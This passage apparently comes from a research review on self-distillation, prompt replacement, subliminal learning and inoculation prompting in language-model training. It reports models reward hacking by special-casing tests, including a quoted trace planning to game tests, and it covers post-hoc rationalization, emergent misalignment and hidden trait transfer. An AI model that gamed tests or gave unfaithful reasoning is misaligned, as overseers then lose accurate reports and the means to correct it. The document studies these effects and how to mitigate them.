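In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) varied what the teacher saw. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on new problems from the same dataset after 100 training steps.

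| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| The correct answer and a polished solution | 3.1 |
| The correct answer and a full reasoning trace | 2.4 |

If the student had mainly been learning answers, a teacher given the wrong answer should have done harm. Most of the gain came even when the teacher had no solution, probably because the teacher ran in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, while the student answered directly during training. The teacher's scores would then have passed some of the model's existing reasoning ability to the student.

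*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) calls such teachers "thinking switches". Results in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) fit this explanation. When thinking was turned off for both teacher and student, training lowered the student's direct-answer scores by 0.7 to 2.2 points and barely changed its scores with thinking.

The solution can matter. In SmolLM3-3B, another small model, a full reasoning trace added two points over training with no solution at step 50. By step 100, however, every version Zhang, Chow and colleagues compared had fallen below the untrained model. When they trained the students on long attempts written in thinking mode, both models got worse instead of better.

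### Correct explanations that make a model worse

The most direct test of training on hinted text comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They made two training sets from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each with 800 correct responses. The model wrote one set without help and the other with a full worked solution in the prompt. Fine-tuning on each set gave these scores on three math tests:

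| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

A filter on the final answer would have accepted every response in both sets, although the texts were very different. In a separate sample of 100 problems, the model used about 13,000 tokens and 183 expressions of uncertainty per response without help, and about 1,900 tokens and nine such expressions when given the solution.

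A model trained on the short responses learns to go straight to a conclusion, which works only if it can already get the answer without reasoning through the problem. This looks like a loss of skill, since nothing in the results suggests that the model's objective was anything other than the right answer.

Length could explain part of the drop, since the two sets differed so much, but another experiment suggests that removing the hesitation itself hurts accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 800 of their own correct responses, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0% and the 32B version from 80.0% to 43.3%. These are drops of only six and 11 questions on a 30-question test, but three other models also got worse. Kim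 and colleagues also penalized ten words such as "wait" and "perhaps" during ordinary reinforcement learning, and saw a similar but smaller decline.

Showing the model only the answer, as STaR does, probably does less damage. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution in the prompt and left only the short final write-up, the model again wrote about 12,000 tokens with 160 expressions of uncertainty. However, they didn't fine-tune on those responses. Robert and Qader report a similar pattern in on-policy training of thinking models. Full demonstrations became harmful when the models were allowed long answers, while a final answer alone left performance close to its starting level.

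Cutting hesitation can also help. On a set of chemistry questions, SDPO was more accurate than GRPO and gave shorter responses. Kim and colleagues point out that the set has only six main types of question. A model may not need to explore alternatives on a type of question it has practiced, but it often needs to on unfamiliar math problems.

### Does the student become overconfident?

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had models state their confidence after each answer. On a tool-use test, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 97.1% and was right 64.7% of the time. After self-distillation from a teacher that saw demonstrations, its average stated confidence rose to 99.6% and its accuracy to 67.6%. It now almost always stated the maximum confidence, and the chance that a correct answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09.

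The researchers call this worsening overconfidence, but their figures only partly support that. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight before-and-after comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence. The ranking of right answers over wrong ones also improved in some cases. On science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B's ranking score rose from 0.31 to 0.39 with the same training.

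It is also unclear whether the poor calibration comes from the teacher seeing the answer. GRPO has no such teacher, but its average calibration error on the tool-use test was 0.304, almost the same as SDPO's 0.298. The results do show that a model can become more accurate this way without learning when its answers are likely to be wrong.

To correct this, the trainer relabels the data again, replacing the confidence figure in the training text with the share of the model's own attempts that succeeded and changing the teacher's context to match. After this training, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 69.9% on the tool-use test and was right 70.6% of the time.

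### Justifying a fixed conclusion

The most serious objection to rationalization is that it trains a model to defend conclusions it has already reached. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify a predetermined answer and don't reflect how the model got it. A hinted explanation fits that description because the model sees the answer before writing the explanation. A safety reviewer who relied on such explanations could miss the real reason for a decision.

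STaR removes the hint before training, though, so the model practices writing an argument that reaches the right answer from the question alone, rather than directly practicing how to justify an answer it was given. It could learn to write such arguments by reasoning, or by settling on an answer early and arguing for it.

Zelikman and colleagues did see a problem when they left some hints in the training prompts so that the model wouldn't forget how to use them. From these examples, the model appeared to learn that the hinted option was always right. In one case it explained that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then gave the hinted answer, "train station". This is the closest the STaR experiments came to the behavior the objection predicts.

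Models also do this without any known use of STaR. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 frontier models and a pretrained model. In one example, a model answered "no" to two opposite questions and changed its argument to fit. The researchers considered whether the different wording had simply led the model to recall different facts, but several other results suggested rationalization.

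*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. An early answer doesn't by itself make the explanation misleading, since a person may know an answer at once and then give the correct reason for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for this distinction. Models with strong prior beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful explanations were more common when those beliefs were weak.

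None of these three studies isolates rationalization as the cause, because they examine finished models whose training differed in many ways. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) comes closer because it develops measures for reasoning that a model writes backward from a known answer. Kim and colleagues compared training with and without the solution in view, but they measured accuracy, not whether the explanations were faithful.

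A direct test could adapt their design by fine-tuning two copies of a model on correct explanations of the same problems, matched for length. One copy would train on explanations written with the answer in view, and the other on explanations written without it. The tester would then insert an error into each copy's explanations of new problems and let it continue to an answer. If the error changed the answer less often for the copy trained on explanations written with the answer in view, that would be evidence that rationalization had made the model's answers depend less on its reasoning.

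## Training an output under a different prompt from the one that produced it

Before training, STaR deletes the hint from the prompt, so the model learns to write without it what it first wrote with it. Trainers can do the same with any instruction. They sample an output y for a task x under a generation prompt c, then train the model to produce it under a different training prompt c′, by reducing

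−log π(y | x, c′), with y drawn from π₀(y | x, c)

where π₀ is the model before training. Given unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the trained model behaves under c′ exactly as the original model behaved under c.

When c′ contains no special instruction, this is context distillation. A developer might write a long prompt that makes a model check its arithmetic, sample answers with that prompt, and then train the model on those answers with the prompt removed. The model then checks its arithmetic without being told to. Developers often train the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, as in on-policy self-distillation, because these probabilities carry more information than the sampled text.

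Hindsight instruction relabeling also replaces the instruction, but with one that describes what the output achieved. In prompt replacement, the new prompt may have little to do with the output, so the effect depends on which traces of the old prompt remain in the text. Filtering the outputs seems to offer some protection. For example, a trainer could sample under a prompt that encourages cheating, discard every answer that cheats and train on the rest.

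### Honest answers that increased cheating

Azarbal and colleagues tested this case in their coding experiment. In the system prompt, they encouraged GPT-4o-mini to special-case and warned that it would get no reward unless it passed the tests, one of which was always wrong. A language model judge classified 28% of the model's solutions as special-casing at least one test. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, picked ones that didn't special-case, and filtered the results again. They also checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

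GPT-4o-mini was then trained on these solutions in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt, and the hacking rate fell. Prompt replacement removed the encouragement, and the hacking rate on new problems of the same kind rose significantly above that of the untrained model.

Prompt replacement with honest solutions led to nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. This comparison overstates the effect because standard training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model could learn to limit its hacking to such prompts. Comparing the two versions trained on honest solutions is more informative because they differed only in the prompt.

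Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. After training with the encouragement removed from the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hacking rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more after this prompt replacement than after standard training on the same solutions.

### Reasoning, selection and missed hacks

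The simplest explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one trace, where the task is to return the largest of three numbers, the model decides to "enforce the return of the first argument in specific cases" to satisfy the tests, then writes correct code. Most traces were less suspicious, and the researchers considered only two of ten randomly chosen ones clearly suspicious.

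A small model of training shows how honest examples could have this effect. Suppose the log-odds of some trait are the sum of a general tendency and an effect of the particular prompt. Let p be the chance of the trait under the training prompt before training, and q its share of the training examples. The first training step then changes the general tendency in proportion to

q − p

If the trainer keeps every output, q is the chance that an output shows the trait under the generation prompt. The general tendency then rises when the generation prompt elicits more of the trait than the training prompt does, and falls when it elicits less.

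Training should reduce special-casing itself, since q is 0 for it in the filtered data. But q is 32% for stated intentions to pass the tests, and GPT-4o-mini presumably reasoned this way less often without encouragement, so training should make such reasoning more common. The hacking rate depends on both changes. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of its attempts and follows through in half of those, so its hacking rate is 5%. If training makes it consider special-casing in 40% of attempts but follow through in only 25% of those, the hacking rate doubles to 10%, even though no training example special-cased the tests.

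GPT-4.1 may have improved because it already thought about the tests in most of its attempts, so training could add little of this reasoning. Longer training on honest answers might push the follow-through rate close to zero and eventually reverse the rise in GPT-4o-mini.

Selection is another possible explanation, because problems that offer little chance to special-case are more likely to pass the filter. The data might therefore contain too many cases where the model considers cheating but has no good way to do it. Drawing ten solutions per problem limits this effect, since even a problem with an 80% hacking rate yields at least one honest solution 89% of the time. Selection also can't explain the gap between the two versions by itself, since both trained on the same solutions.

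That argument doesn't rule out missed hacks as easily, because they would do more damage once the prompt no longer accounts for them. In Countdown-Code, even a few missed hacks led to widespread cheating after reinforcement learning. But Azarbal and colleagues first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, in which the model reasons, then picks one of two programs. They knew which program special-cased, so the filter didn't depend on a judge.

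### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Some of the effect could also come from patterns that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when they have no apparent connection to the trait, which is called subliminal learning. The usual experiment is a form of prompt replacement. A teacher model with a system prompt about loving owls continues lists of numbers, and a program removes anything that isn't a number. A student that starts as a copy of the same model trains on the lists without the system prompt. It then names owls as its favorite animal more often than a student trained on ordinary lists.

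In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found that the effect is real but uneven. One of their Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students trained on number lists from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect. A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, so a content filter would have had little to detect.

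*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains how training on numbers can transfer a preference. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which changes what the teacher writes about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns the same shift predicts the numbers better and also acquires the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept its system prompt, almost none of the preference reached the student. The mechanism also explains why subliminal learning rarely works between different models. Each model represents a preference differently, so the numbers that help one model reconstruct the shift don't help another.

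The student may show the trait only under a familiar prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students under one system prompt and tested them under others. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank sets the add-on's size. For each training prompt, the table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named wolves at the rank that gave the strongest effect. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time.

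| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" (rank 32) | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" (rank 8) | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |

The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

Subliminal learning can transfer more than a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters in words after training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had practiced letter counting. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work in which misalignment passed from teacher to student.

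In the coding experiment, the effect transferred to other models, which is evidence against a purely subliminal explanation. The experiment also used only 146 solutions, compared with 10,000 number lists in a typical subliminal experiment, although each solution contains much more text. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the solutions, so subliminal learning may have added to it there. Azarbal guessed that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. If these guesses are right, more of the effect in GPT-4o-mini comes from something other than visible reasoning about tests.

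### Does training reinforce the computation or the text?

Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, takes it as support for his view, held since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward rather than giving the model a goal. If so, a grader who rewards honest code also strengthens whatever produced that code, including the thought of special-casing.

Critics of this reading accept that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model write that reasoning more often. This is almost true by definition, since the reasoning is part of the text that training makes more likely. But they argue that this doesn't mean training strengthens the internal process that originally produced the text. Training changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the text more likely, and the easiest way could be to strengthen a different process.

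Prompt replacement is an awkward test of the second claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions with the encouraging prompt, but the training step left that prompt out, so the model couldn't have repeated exactly the same computation. The experiment is good evidence that correct outcomes don't guarantee good training, but much weaker evidence about hidden computations.

The most useful missing comparison would train on the code alone. If hacking still rose with the prompt removed, the cause would have to be something in the code itself, presumably a subliminal effect. If hacking no longer rose, the written reasoning would probably be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this comparison would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning to leave out the tests. The comparison could also separate traces that consider special-casing and explicitly reject it from those that just move on, because learning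 to reject a hack might reduce cheating.

Work on subliminal learning gives some indirect evidence. Blank and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's text developed an internal shift closely aligned with the teacher's, so in that case training did recover something like the original computation. But both they and Nief and colleagues found that the preference no longer transferred when they trained all the weights. The same text could therefore produce a model with or without the teacher's preference, depending on which weight changes were easiest to make. This favors the critics' account, at least for number lists.

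### Requesting the flaw during training

If removing a bad instruction before training makes a model worse, adding one might make it better. Inoculation prompting adds one when the training data teach something unwanted along with something useful. The trainer requests the unwanted part in the training prompt and leaves that request out at test time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other requests in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt requested capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that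 answered in French.

All the answers are in Spanish, so q is 1. Under a neutral prompt, p is close to 0, and the push toward Spanish, q − p, is at its strongest. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, a tenth of that push remains. Tan and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, saying that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

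They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misbehavior for three datasets. One dataset contained only odd but harmless artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. But when tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behavior, including writing insecure code. Inoculation seems to protect mainly against what the instruction describes.

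Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently tested the same idea on small open models, including on reward hacking. They trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that only worked on the test shown in the problem. Adding an instruction to write such code to the training prompts reduced hacking after training. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was a hack. The model could still learn Python syntax and the task format from bad solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts doesn't alone explain the benefit.

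Inoculation also worked in their other settings:

- In restaurant reviews that always had high ratings if they mentioned ambiance, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost Llama 3 8B.
- In math problems where the user's answer was always right, most instructions that treated it as correct made Gemma 2B less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
- In replies from an online debate forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic, four of five instructions to be rude lowered Qwen2-7B's harassment scores.

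Recontextualization changes both prompts. The model samples answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and trains on them under a more permissive one. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues describe it in a second 2025 paper, on mitigating specification gaming (exploiting a flawed reward). Suppose 5% of answers are hacks under the discouraging prompt and 30% under the permissive one. Even if a flawed test doubles the share of hacks in the training data, q (10%) is still below p (30%), so the general tendency to hack should fall. Tan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the idea can reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning.

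| Method | Outputs come from | Training prompt | Change in unprompted misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt replacement in the coding experiment | A prompt encouraging hacks, with hacks removed | No encouragement | Up in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| Inoculation prompting | Existing flawed data | Requests the flaw | Less than with a neutral training prompt |
| Recontextualization | A prompt discouraging misbehavior | More permissive | Down |

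So training tends to strengthen a trait when the training prompt calls for less of it than the outputs contain, and to weaken it when the prompt calls for more. The trait can be a line of reasoning as well as a final answer, which is why filtering the answers didn't prevent the rise in GPT-4o-mini.

### Costs, and instructions that don't work

The rule is to choose the instruction that most strongly elicits the flaw from the untrained model. Wichers and colleagues checked how well the strength of elicitation predicts success. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking in the open model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong math, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.90 for the false pattern in reviews.

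The rule also had clear exceptions. None of the instructions made untrained Qwen2-7B hack, so p was 0 and the rule predicted no benefit, yet inoculation worked. The instruction may have helped by giving the model something specific to attach the behavior to. Small wording changes also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave".

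Safety training can also make bad behavior harder to elicit. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions to be harmful often elicited neither the narrow bad behavior nor broad misalignment, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rephrasings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

An instruction to misbehave could also teach the model to obey such instructions. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with other harmful requests. They also tested inoculation instructions on clean data, which contained no bad behavior. This caused no significant loss on the main tasks, but the model trained on clean forum replies, unlike the coding model, became worse at following ordinary instructions. In the language experiment, inoculating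 GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it less reliable in learning to use capitals.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Inoculation may only tie the behavior to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format of those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated the claim in most runs when the instruction was absent at test time. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%.

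Other prompts also triggered the behavior, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. Results varied widely between runs, from 0% to 90% for the first of these prompts. A different inoculation instruction was much safer, and only prompts very similar to that instruction triggered the behavior again.

The rule doesn't predict that an opposite instruction will elicit the trait, because it treats each prompt's effect as separate. But a neural network generalizes between prompts that it represents similarly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Prompts brought back more of the behavior when they put the model in an internal state close to that of the training prompt, and this similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording did.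 The evidence is a correlation from two behaviors in one family of models.

An invented word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used training prompts that placed the model in an environment marked by a special quarantine token. On new kinds of questions, the rate of misaligned behavior was 17% under the default test prompt, 37% when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and 27% when it mentioned a sandbox. Negated versions of the training prompt often still elicited misbehavior.

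If a model is trained on its own outputs, sampled under the inoculation instruction, the generation prompt and the training prompt are the same, so one would expect little change. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and then asked it unrelated questions. Under the exact training instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Under similar or opposite instructions, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. (They had removed answers containing any word that began with "a" so that the model would have something to learn.) Training another model on its own answers didn't help, so the method isn't a dependable remedy.

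A trainer can also try to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait by showing the model good behavior under prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the trait and gives clean examples varied prompts, including unrelated statements and negated versions of the instruction. This requires knowing which examples are clean, whereas ordinary inoculation requires only a description of the trait.

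*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation that produced the feedback, so that prompting the model later with a label for stricter evaluation can produce better behavior. So far, the evidence for this method comes from two deliberately small experiments.

### How far behavior spreads from its training prompt

Inoculation relies on a behavior staying with its training prompt, while context distillation needs the behavior to carry over to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines which happens. They trained 120 models across 15 system prompts, two base models and four behaviors, including mentioning goblins and reward hacking.

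For each system prompt, the researchers measured the distance between the untrained model's average internal state under that prompt and its average state under the default prompt. The larger the distance, the more the trained behavior tended to stay confined to its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behavior trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The researchers suggest that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona.

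Earlier training can weaken the separation between prompts. After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, it was trained to agree with wrong math under a different prompt, and this agreement spread more to other prompts than it did without the goblin training. The gap in agreement between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. An inoculation instruction that works on a fresh model might therefore fail on one that has already been fine-tuned several times.

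Results for inoculation in reinforcement learning conflict. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues gave the training prompts an extra sentence about the test passing perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time with this sentence and almost never without it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the function that tested its code. The table shows averages over repeated runs for two of their test prompts.

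| Training | Accuracy, default prompt | Hacking, default prompt | Accuracy, hacking forbidden | Hacking, hacking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 41.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with inoculation | 40.0% | 23.3% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 45.1% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 0.0% |

Inoculation only partly reduced hacking, and hacking under the default prompt varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Inoculation also lost the accuracy gain that ordinary training achieved under the prompt forbidding hacks. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and instructions, so it's hard to say which difference matters. In both, the model samples and trains under the same instruction, and the reward then increases hacking. Recontextualization would instead sample under a prompt that discourages hacking,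 so there would be fewer hacks for the reward to reinforce.

Persona-preserving regularization, Zhao and colleagues' own method, keeps the training prompt and adds a penalty when the model's answers under the default prompt become unlikely according to the original model. In reinforcement learning, this nearly eliminated hacking even under the training prompt, probably because the model rarely tried the exploit and so had little chance to be rewarded for it. In supervised training, where every example demonstrated the hack, a similar penalty mostly confined hacking to the training prompt. Qwen3-4B still hacked 74.2% of the time under that prompt, but its rate under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%.
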